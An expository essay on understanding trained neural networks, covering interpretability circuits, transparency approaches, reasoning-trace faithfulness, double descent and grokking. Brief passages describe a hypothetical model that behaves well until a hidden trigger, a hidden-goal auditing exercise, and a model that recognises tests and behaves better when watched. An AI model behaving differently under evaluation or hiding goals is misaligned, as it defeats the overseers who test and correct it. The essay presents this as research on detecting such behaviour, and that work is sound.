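# Understanding AI models without reverse-engineering them: training biases, transparency penalties, readable architectures and reasoning traces

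## Ways of understanding a trained model

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by the network's weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes them on. A small network may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model, which produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, has billions. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers, but a training procedure finds the weights.

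Training needs examples and a way of keeping score. Take n examples, each with an input x and the output y that the engineers want for it, and write f(x; w) for what the network produces when its weights are w. (For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the wanted output is whatever word came next.) The training loss is the average penalty over the examples:

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

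Here ℓ is small when the output is close to the desired one and large when it is far off. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. A network can lower its training loss just by memorising the examples, so researchers hold some examples back and measure the test error, which is how often the trained network gets those examples wrong.

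Neither number shows how the network reaches its answers. Gradient descent changes a weight whenever the change lowers the loss, and it leaves no record of what the weight is for. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well, and the developers get whichever one training happened to reach. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasted this with linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, but there is no comparable guarantee for deep networks. In November 2025, Anthropic still opened the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes research on the insides of its Claude models, by admitting that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

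Not knowing what a model has learned can be harmful even when its test error is low. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. This was correct for the hospital records, because doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that made them look safe. Testing the model on held-back records from the same hospital could not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern.

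### Mechanistic interpretability

The most direct way to understand a trained network is to identify its internal parts and how they compute its outputs, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Much of the work consists of finding circuits, small sets of connected parts that each carry out one identifiable task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, used to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute model with 30 million "features", many of which stand for one recognisable concept, and mapped how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features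 for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

A map of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original, so they then interfered with the original. They suppressed the Texas features, switched on California features that they had found using a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That is about as good as an explanation of a language model gets, and it is expensive. The method gave satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts that the team tried, and even there it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes research confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones, with no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful or complete. When Nick Cammarata of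 the startup Goodfire argued in 2026 that networks may be far more legible than researchers had believed, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. (The figure is best read as a statement of pessimism. Without an agreed measure of explanation, nobody can compute such a percentage.)

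Two of the leading interpretability teams have adopted more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it could check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar move at Anthropic, from fully decomposing networks towards safety work that might prove useful within 18 months. Both teams still look inside models. For instance, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers, though this falls well short of a full account of how the model computes with them. If a full account is a long way off, it matters how much people can learn by other means.

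### Inspection, training and architecture

The usual classification of those other means comes from *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019). Hubinger wanted a guarantee that a model would never behave unacceptably, even on inputs that its trainers could not produce. One of his hard cases, taken from Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Testers cannot write that input, so testing would not expose the model, but someone may publish the factors one day. To rule out such a model, an overseer would have to know something about how it works. Hubinger saw three ways of finding out: inspecting the trained model with tools, rewarding the model during training for being transparent, and choosing an architecture that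 is easier to understand. He expected that some combination of these would be necessary.

Mark Xu's *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021) developed the division by judging each route on the same criteria. Scalability is how easily a method extends to larger models, more data and longer training. Gameability is how much value a tool loses once something optimises against it. Quality is the level and kind of understanding the tool gives.

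Inspection, which includes mechanistic interpretability, scaled poorly in 2021 because it relied on human labour. Xu gave the example of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Researchers had looked through the 64 features of its first layer and decided that 28 were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. This work grows with the number of parts in the network. Inspection also depends on human judgement, so a model could defeat it in any way that it could defeat human judgement. Xu thought the most likely source of trouble was a model that had learned to appear well behaved during training while pursuing some other goal. He left it to experiments to determine how much understanding inspection would provide.

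Training for transparency means adding a term to the loss, called a transparency regulariser, that penalises the model for being hard to understand. Because a computer applies the penalty, the method should scale as long as calculating the penalty takes little compute. The method is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once someone optimises for it. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty through changes that leave the model as obscure as before. The penalty must also be differentiable, so that a computer can follow its slope downhill. Xu reasoned that people would only manage to write such functions for simple properties, so the understanding gained would be weak. One existing example was tree regularisation, which penalises a network when only a long series of yes-or-no questions can imitate it. Xu did not think it made networks more interpretable.

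Xu knew of no transparent architecture that could compete with ordinary networks, and he doubted that a readable design would stay readable under optimization. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a component called the "value net", but nothing in its training guarantees that this component computes only the value of a position. A decision tree is easy to follow with five variables but hopeless to follow with five million. Xu also cites an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution. One of its logic gates had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without it because it relied on a physical interaction that no engineer had foreseen.

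These were judgements from the armchair, as Xu more or less acknowledged by calling several of the questions empirical.

### Two routes outside the division

The division covers ways of making or examining a particular model, but not the study of the training procedure itself. Hubinger added that in 2022, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, and called it training process transparency, which means knowing when and why features of a model emerge. Part of it is the study of inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If gradient descent reliably reaches one kind of solution, a developer knows something about a model before inspecting its weights. Hubinger believed that this work depends on inspection, because nobody can understand how a model changes without understanding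 it at some point during training. That seems too strong. One of his own examples of progress was research on double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, and researchers can chart that curve without inspecting the models' internals. But the curve is a regularity across many training runs, and it may reveal little about any one model.

The remaining route is to read what the model writes. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces while working towards an answer. Such traces have become routine since Hubinger drew his map in 2019, and reading them takes no special tools. There is reason to expect them to be informative, because each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. The text can therefore hold intermediate results, like the written steps of a long multiplication. But a model can also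 do a good deal of computing between one word and the next, as the Dallas example shows, and the trace may be a plausible account of an answer that the model reached in another way.

Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which conveys something useful without necessarily showing the mechanism. He counted people's accounts of their own actions as post-hoc explanations, since they are unlikely to reveal how brains work. Which category a reasoning trace belongs to depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness may also change over time. One reason Lindsey gives for Anthropic's change of priorities is the worry that reading outputs and traces will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

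### What would count as understanding

Every route aims at understanding, but John Wentworth objected in a comment on Xu's post that nobody knows what "understanding a model" must include if it is to rule out bad behaviour. Lipton's strictest definition is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, is harder to step through than a compact neural network, which conflicts with the common belief that some kinds of model are readable by nature. Simulatability depends on size, and researchers still treat it that way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

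Barnett (2019), in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, noticed a different problem with Lipton's definition. Monte Carlo tree search plays games by trying out many possible sequences of moves, counting which tend to win, and spending more effort on those. Anyone can learn how it works, but nobody can carry out a strong program's search in reasonable time, since a person who could would play as well as the program. Under Lipton's definition, such a program is therefore uninterpretable, which seems wrong.

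Barnett therefore split the idea in two. A model has decision simulatability if a person can step through its procedure and arrive at the same output. It has theory simulatability if a person who has studied it for a few hours could then operate it without access to it, using a pen and blank paper, however long that took. Tree search has theory simulatability, but an ordinary image classifier does not, because someone who had studied its weights for a few hours would still not know how to classify a picture without them.

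Commenters pointed out that a large decision tree also fails Barnett's test, since nobody could remember all its questions, and he agreed. They also suggested that every network might pass, since someone with the training data could in principle retrain it by hand. Barnett answered that this would show only that the training procedure is understandable, whereas people care about understanding the model. The same distinction limits what anyone can learn from studying inductive bias. He accepted that his notion was close to compressibility, meaning whether a person can find a short description that does the model's job, and said he had not meant it as a precise definition.

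Nobody will work through a large language model's computation by hand under either version. We need pass-or-fail tests for partial understanding, and we use three here.

**Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** This is simulatability without the requirement that a person follow every step of the computation. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it by giving people a formula and multiple-choice questions about its output. A correct prediction is better evidence of understanding when the inputs are less like those already seen. For example, predicting what the pneumonia model would do in triage would have taken some insight, while predicting that it would keep doing well on more records from the same hospital would have taken none.

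**Predicting the effect of a change to the model.** Different mechanisms can produce the same answers but often respond differently when the model is changed. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which should not have happened if the model had merely memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin". Claims about inductive bias can be tested in the same way, by predicting the effect of changing the model's size or training.

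**Detecting conduct that the developers did not intend.** A person could predict every answer of the RSA-2048 model for years and still fail to detect such conduct. Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, which is understanding some chosen part of a model well, from worst-case transparency, which is being able to tell whether a given property exists anywhere in the model. Ruling out unintended conduct requires worst-case transparency. Finding an instance of it is easier, but can still be too hard for people who see only the model's behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, teams searched a model for a goal that its trainers had hidden there, and the team with only ordinary access failed to find it, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (March 2025).

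The same difficulty arises in released models, where nobody planted it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's standard alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%.

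## Double descent in solvable models and training sweeps

Some of the clearest evidence that training favours certain solutions comes from a puzzle about model size. Classical statistics teaches that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, such as a neural network's weights). A model with too few parameters cannot represent the pattern in the data. Statisticians call the resulting error bias, which is distinct from inductive bias. A model with too many parameters fits the noise in its particular training examples, so a different sample would have produced quite different predictions. Statisticians call this error variance. The best model is at the bottom of the U, well short of a perfect fit to the training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes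 a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

Neural networks break this rule. Engineers routinely train them to fit every example, and the networks often predict well anyway. Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U is only the left-hand part of a longer curve. Test error falls, climbs to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. The researchers named this pattern double descent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier.

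### A regression with an exact answer

Linear regression is simple enough for mathematicians to calculate the whole curve. Each example has p input numbers, its features, and an output that adds them up with fixed weights and some noise:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + noise

The model has to estimate the b's from n examples. The accuracy of its estimates depends on the number of parameters per example, g = p/n; the strength of the signal, r² = b₁² + … + bₚ²; and the variance of the noise, s².

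When g is below 1, there are more examples than unknowns, and least squares gives a single best set of weights. When g is above 1, there are more unknowns than examples, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. For instance, if the only example has features (1, 2) and output 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

Gradient descent that starts from zero always ends at (1, 2). Each step adds a multiple of the example's features to the weights, so the weights can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), which meets the set of solutions once. That point is also the shortest solution, with a squared length of 5, against 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0). Any other solution adds a component at right angles to the example's features, which makes the weights longer without changing the fit. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless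 Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any number of examples, provided the steps are small enough. The preference for this minimum-norm solution is a very pure case of inductive bias, because it comes entirely from the starting point and the update rule rather than from the loss or the data.

Hastie and colleagues then worked out the excess test error, which is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free answer on a new input. For independent random features that all vary equally, and for large n and p, it is

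s² · g/(1 − g) when g < 1

r² · (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g > 1

The noise terms grow without limit as g approaches 1 from either side. The r² term appears only past the threshold, where n examples cover just n of the p directions. Those directions contain, on average, a fraction n/p, or 1/g, of the squared length of the true weights, and the model learns nothing about the rest.

With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the error at g = 2 is 1 × (1 − 1/2) + 0.25/1 = 0.75. The table gives some other values, along with the squared length of the learned weights, which comes from a formula in the same work.

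| g = p/n | Excess test error | Squared length of learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1, and the fitted model does worse than this near the threshold. In the second descent, the error reaches its minimum at g = 2, where it is three times the error at g = 0.5, and then rises slowly towards 1. With features like these, the second descent never reaches a lower error than the first.

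The table also shows that adding data can increase the error. With 1,000 features, going from 500 examples (g = 2) to about 909 (g = 1.1) more than triples it. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), by Preetum Nakkiran, studies this effect by fixing the number of features and varying the number of examples.

Larger models can have lower error if the features are of a different kind. If the model is missing some features that matter, each one it gains brings it closer to the truth, and Hastie and colleagues showed that the lowest error can then lie past the threshold. If the features are instead many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, each extra measurement improves the estimate of those quantities. The error can then keep falling however large g is, which is closer to what people observe in neural networks. A penalty on the squared weights, the linear counterpart of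 weight decay, also changes the curve. For equally varying random features, a well-chosen penalty gives lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every value of g. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly warns against reading double descent as a law that larger models generalise better, and adds that the linear model doesn't learn its own features as deep networks do.

### Why the error peaks

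The formula shows where the peak is, and ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* offers an account of why it is there. The part of the prediction error that blows up is a sum, with one term for each direction in which the training inputs vary. Each term multiplies three factors:

(1/σ) × (extent of the test input in that direction) × (unavoidable training error in that direction)

Here σ is a singular value, which measures how much the training inputs vary along the direction. "Unavoidable" error is the error that the best possible linear model would still make on the training data.

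A small example has all three factors. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the second feature barely varies. The correct outputs are 1 and 1.1, but the second is mistakenly recorded as 1.2. The only weights that fit both recorded outputs are (1, 2). Fitting the data divides the recording error of 0.1 by 0.1, which produces an error of 1 in the second weight. On a test input of (0, 1), the model predicts 2 instead of 1. On a test input of (1, 0.05), which resembles the training inputs, it is off by only 0.05.

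ICLR Blogposts tested the account on three real datasets (California house prices, diabetes and national life expectancy) and a synthetic one, removing one factor at a time. Setting the small singular values to zero shrank or eliminated the spike, as did restricting the test inputs to the directions in which the training inputs varied most. To remove the third factor, the experiment replaced the real outputs with the predictions of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset, so that a perfect linear fit existed. This eliminated the spike.

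The first factor explains why the peak occurs at the threshold. Each new example tends to overlap with earlier ones, so the data usually vary less along the new direction it adds than along the last one added. The directions with the least variation appear when the number of examples is about equal to the number of features. After that, further examples can only add variation along existing directions. The third factor can come from a missing feature or a curved relationship that a straight line cannot follow, as well as from random noise, so a peak can appear even when every label is correct.

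### Sweeps over size, time and data

Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers train many of them and plot the results. Belkin and colleagues began with networks whose first layer was random and frozen, which turns training into a regression. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve before the peak. The learned coefficients were largest at the peak and shrank beyond it, as expected from the minimum-norm account. Fully trained networks with one hidden layer and forests of decision trees gave similar curves. For the networks, trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, one for each of the ten outputs on each example.

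Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, pointed out that the forest experiment changed its method at the threshold. The researchers enlarged the trees up to that point, then added more trees and averaged them, which usually reduces error anyway. In the network experiment, each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it were trained from scratch. As Shah read the charts, accuracy at the threshold rose from about 80% to about 85% without this reuse, and the bump that remained might have been noise. The researchers thought the bump was still clearly visible.

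Shah changed his mind when he saw the much larger sweeps in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues. They varied the width of two kinds of image-recognition network and of Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, trained to translate. Some of the image networks made 4,000 passes, or epochs, through the training data. They also gave a fraction of the training images random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a moderate amount of this label noise produced a clear peak at the interpolation threshold, while clean labels produced only a plateau. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, there was a peak even with clean labels. Making the training data harder to fit, for example with more noise or more examples, moved the peak towards larger models.

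To bring these results together, the researchers replaced the number of parameters with effective model complexity, the largest training set that a procedure can fit almost perfectly:

EMC = the largest n for which average training error on n examples is at most ε

They set ε to 0.1 and hypothesized that more complexity helps when EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may hurt when the two are close. Longer training raises EMC, so a large network should pass the point where the two are equal during a single run, and it did. With 20% label noise, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again, so further training undid the overfitting. A medium-sized network could only just fit the data by the end of training. Its test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, and it did best when stopped early. A small network's test error declined throughout.

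Adding data has the opposite effect and can push a network that was well past the threshold back towards it. At some model sizes, Transformers trained on 18,000 sentence pairs translated worse than those trained on 4,000. Nakkiran and colleagues admitted that the hypothesis was informal. They had no principled way to choose ε and did not define how far from the threshold is far enough.

### Where the peak vanishes, and where it does harm

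All these experiments trained networks for much longer than most engineers would. Engineers usually use early stopping, which ends training when error on held-back data stops improving. Belkin and colleagues suspected that this practice had hidden the peak from earlier researchers. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and image Transformers improve with size, and suggests early stopping as one reason. It also questions whether the number of parameters is a good measure of a non-linear model's complexity. If it is not, part of the curve's odd shape may come from plotting error against parameter count.

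Even under conditions that favour double descent, a network can fit its training data perfectly without showing it. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained simple networks of three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. All three eventually fitted the true and false labels about equally well, but only the seven-layer network showed double descent. Its test loss fell for about 100 epochs while it learned the correct labels, rose until about epoch 7,000 while it learned the wrong ones, and then fell again.

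Kubo and colleagues looked for the difference in the networks' internal activity. For each class, they compared a network's average activity on correctly labelled images (frogs labelled as frogs) with its activity on mislabelled ones (frogs labelled as something else). The two grew further apart in the later layers, which could let the network memorise the false labels without disturbing how it handled ordinary frogs. This separation may be necessary for a second descent, but it cannot be enough, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent.

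Large diffusion models, which generate images, start to reproduce their training pictures when they train for too long. This happens even though they learn by removing artificial noise from those pictures, a regression problem in which very large models might be expected to benefit from a second descent. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a solvable model and with networks of up to about 240 million parameters, trained on small grey photographs of faces. During training, each of the n pictures appears with m different patterns of noise, and the model has to fit every combination. In the solvable model, this moves the peak in test loss from p = n to p = nm, where p is the number of random features. Since m is often around 2,000, the peak lies far beyond the usual range of model sizes. But the test loss starts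 to rise much earlier, at about p = n, and past the peak it settles above its first minimum.

The inductive bias itself causes this. The function that best fits the training task, averaged over all possible noise, steers every noisy image towards one of the training pictures. Gradient descent picks a well-behaved solution, as it does in regression, but here that solution comes close to copying the training pictures. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting. A weight penalty in the solvable model and early stopping in the face experiments each removed both the peak and the high plateau in test loss, and the largest models then did best. Whether a preference for well-behaved solutions helps or hurts therefore depends on what the training objective rewards.

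### Are larger models simpler?

In December 2019, Hubinger's *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* drew a more general conclusion from the sweeps. He argued that at the interpolation threshold gradient descent has perhaps one realistic way to fit the data, so its bias toward some solutions over others has no effect. Past the threshold many solutions fit the data perfectly, and he concluded that the second descent must come from which of them gradient descent reaches. A follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, used this argument against a belief he had sometimes heard, that inductive bias will stop mattering as models and datasets grow. The belief borrows from Bayesian statistics, in which enough evidence overwhelms any prior assumptions. Hubinger replied that the data are already fitted past the threshold, so every further improvement comes from the assumptions built into training.

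He also argued that if gradient descent prefers simple solutions, then among models with zero training error the larger ones must be simpler, because they offer more solutions to select from. He meant that their "essential complexity" would be lower if someone could measure it, not that they have fewer parameters. He doubted that their weights would have a shorter exact description, because weights contain a lot of meaningless noise. He cared about this because he thought a preference for simplicity might favour models with aims of their own, though that inference needs separate arguments.

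Shah accepted that networks have strong inductive biases. A network that can memorise random labels still generalises when trained on real ones, and its ability to fit the data can't alone explain this. He was surprised that the bias keeps helping after the training error reaches zero. But he thought Hubinger was generalising from the wrong regime. Double descent concerns models with more capacity than they need to fit their data, whereas Shah expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised because there is so much data. Even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could not fit all of its training text.

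They also disagreed about the mechanism. Shah objected that whatever selects good solutions operates throughout training and at every model size, so it should help at the threshold too. Hubinger answered that training fits the data first, that its other biases only decide between solutions that fit equally well, and that there are fewest such solutions at the threshold. Shah did not accept this, because engineers usually include a penalty on the weights from the first step. He found the explanation from regression more convincing. In that account, there is only one way to memorise the noise at the threshold but many beyond it, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm. He could not believe that this extended to training time, because a network would have to memorise the noise in a damaging way and later rearrange itself to memorise the same noise harmlessly. The seven-layer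 network that Kubo and colleagues trained in 2026 seems to have done roughly that.

Hubinger seems right that inductive bias is important past the threshold. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, isolated the effect by fitting curves with polynomials and varying how strongly the set-up favoured low-degree terms. Below the threshold, the setting made no difference to the result. Above it, the setting could raise or lower the test error, though a wide range of values worked well. Whether this carries over to the largest models depends on Shah's question about regimes, and the absence of a peak in studies of language models suggests that he was right to ask it. Still, even a model with too much data to memorise will meet inputs unlike anything in that data, and something other than the examples has to determine how it responds to them.

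The claim about simplicity is much shakier, because "simple" has several meanings. One commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* distinguished smoothness from having a short description. A tall square wave is easy to describe but not at all smooth, and a penalty on large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. The evidence also depends on how simplicity is measured. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, which favours Hubinger's claim. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measured the complexity of what image networks had learned by counting "effective parameters". Past the threshold, the count for test images fell as the networks grew while the count for training images kept rising, so whether the larger network is simpler by this measure depends on which images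 are used.

Hubinger also reasoned in the other direction, that if two models fit the data equally well, the one that generalises better must be simpler. The regression table contradicts this if simple means having small weights. Between g = 2 and g = 5 the squared length of the weights drops from 0.75 to 0.26, but the error rises from 0.75 to 0.86, because the weights have shrunk by losing signal as well as noise. One could insist that the better predictor is simpler in some other sense, but then "simpler" would mean little more than "predicts better", and nobody could learn anything new from the sweeps about what large models are like inside.

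That limit applies to test-error curves in general. They pass one of the three earlier tests of understanding, which is predicting the effect of a change. Someone who knows the sweeps can say how more label noise or a longer run is likely to affect a network near its threshold. But each point on the curve is an average over inputs that resemble the training data, so Hubinger's RSA-2048 model would produce the same curve as a model that never misbehaves. The curve also doesn't show how a network gets its answers. In regression, a proof identifies the solution that training selects, but for neural networks, researchers have had to look for it inside the network. They have made the most progress on grokking, in small networks that learn a single task.

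## Grokking in small networks

A network groks when it fits its training examples early but only starts getting new examples right much later, with no change to the data or the training method. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* after seeing it in networks that were learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2.

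In their most famous run, a Transformer with about 400,000 parameters learned to divide modulo 97. The researchers trained it on a random half of the 9,312 entries in the division table and tested it on the other half. They gave the network every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network got almost every training entry right within 1,000 steps, but it did little better than guessing on the test entries for the first 100,000. It took close to a million steps to get almost all of the test entries right, long after early stopping would have ended the run.

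The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the researchers trained networks on 25–30% of the table, and within that range removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy tended to rise together. Of the changes to training that Power and colleagues tried, weight decay helped most. This rule steadily shrinks a network's weights unless the data keep them large. With it, networks needed less than half as much data as with most of the alternatives. Yet the famous run used no weight decay, which the researchers mention only in an appendix. This later posed a problem for several explanations of grokking.

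### A circuit that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It fitted the training pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 epochs. They found that the trained network places numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. The method is small enough to follow by hand with a modulus of p = 7, for example with a = 5 and b = 4.

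The network first turns each number a into the values of two waves, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where k is the frequency. These values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around the circle, so 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). At a higher frequency, each step from one number to the next goes further around the circle.

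The middle of the network then combines these coordinates, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

If A and B are the angles for 5 and 4, the result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. Going nine sevenths of the way round a circle ends in the same place as going two sevenths, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 7.

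Finally, it scores every candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. Every wrong answer scores less than 1. The network adds up each candidate's scores for several frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
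|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

Extra frequencies help because the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while the ranking of the wrong answers changes from one frequency to another. With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

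A formula can match a network's answers even if the network computes them another way, so the researchers tested theirs by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which means the parts the formula left out had been increasing the loss overall.

### Before the jump

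Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could go back and measure how much it contributed to the network's performance at each point in training. They called such quantities progress measures and used two main ones. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, which shows how well the circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

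For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the training loss while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall as the network gradually came to rely on the circuit instead of the memorised answers. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, with the circuit already formed, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers, and the total size of the weights and the test loss both dropped sharply.

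Measurements taken from outside the model could describe this curve but not explain it. Hubinger's view that research on training depends on inspecting the model fits this case well, though it seemed too strong for double descent.

The explanation came only after training had finished, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nobody could have known to track frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 until the run had ended. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

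### Circuits that cost less

The three phases don't explain why training replaces a solution that already fits the data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the size of the weights each solution needs. Even when a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by making its scores more extreme. This usually takes larger weights, while weight decay pushes weights to be smaller. If the network contains both a memorising circuit and a generalising one, training gradually strengthens whichever gives more extreme scores for weights of a given size, which the paper calls the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but is learned more slowly.

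A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. The addition circuit can handle new pairs without storing anything more. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the addition circuit did not. The researchers also took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed from 100% to almost nothing, which they named ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking is impressive evidence for the theory because the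 test curves alone gave no reason to expect it.

A further prediction was less successful. It was that with a dataset close to the critical size, both circuits might end up contributing to the network's output, leaving it with middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended that way, but the theory implied only that this outcome was possible.

The theory relies on weight decay, but the famous division run grokked without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that something else in gradient descent also favors efficient circuits, but works more slowly on its own.

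### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, blamed the delay on how training begins. In lazy training, the weights move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network behaves like a linear model:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (slope of f at w₀) · (w − w₀)

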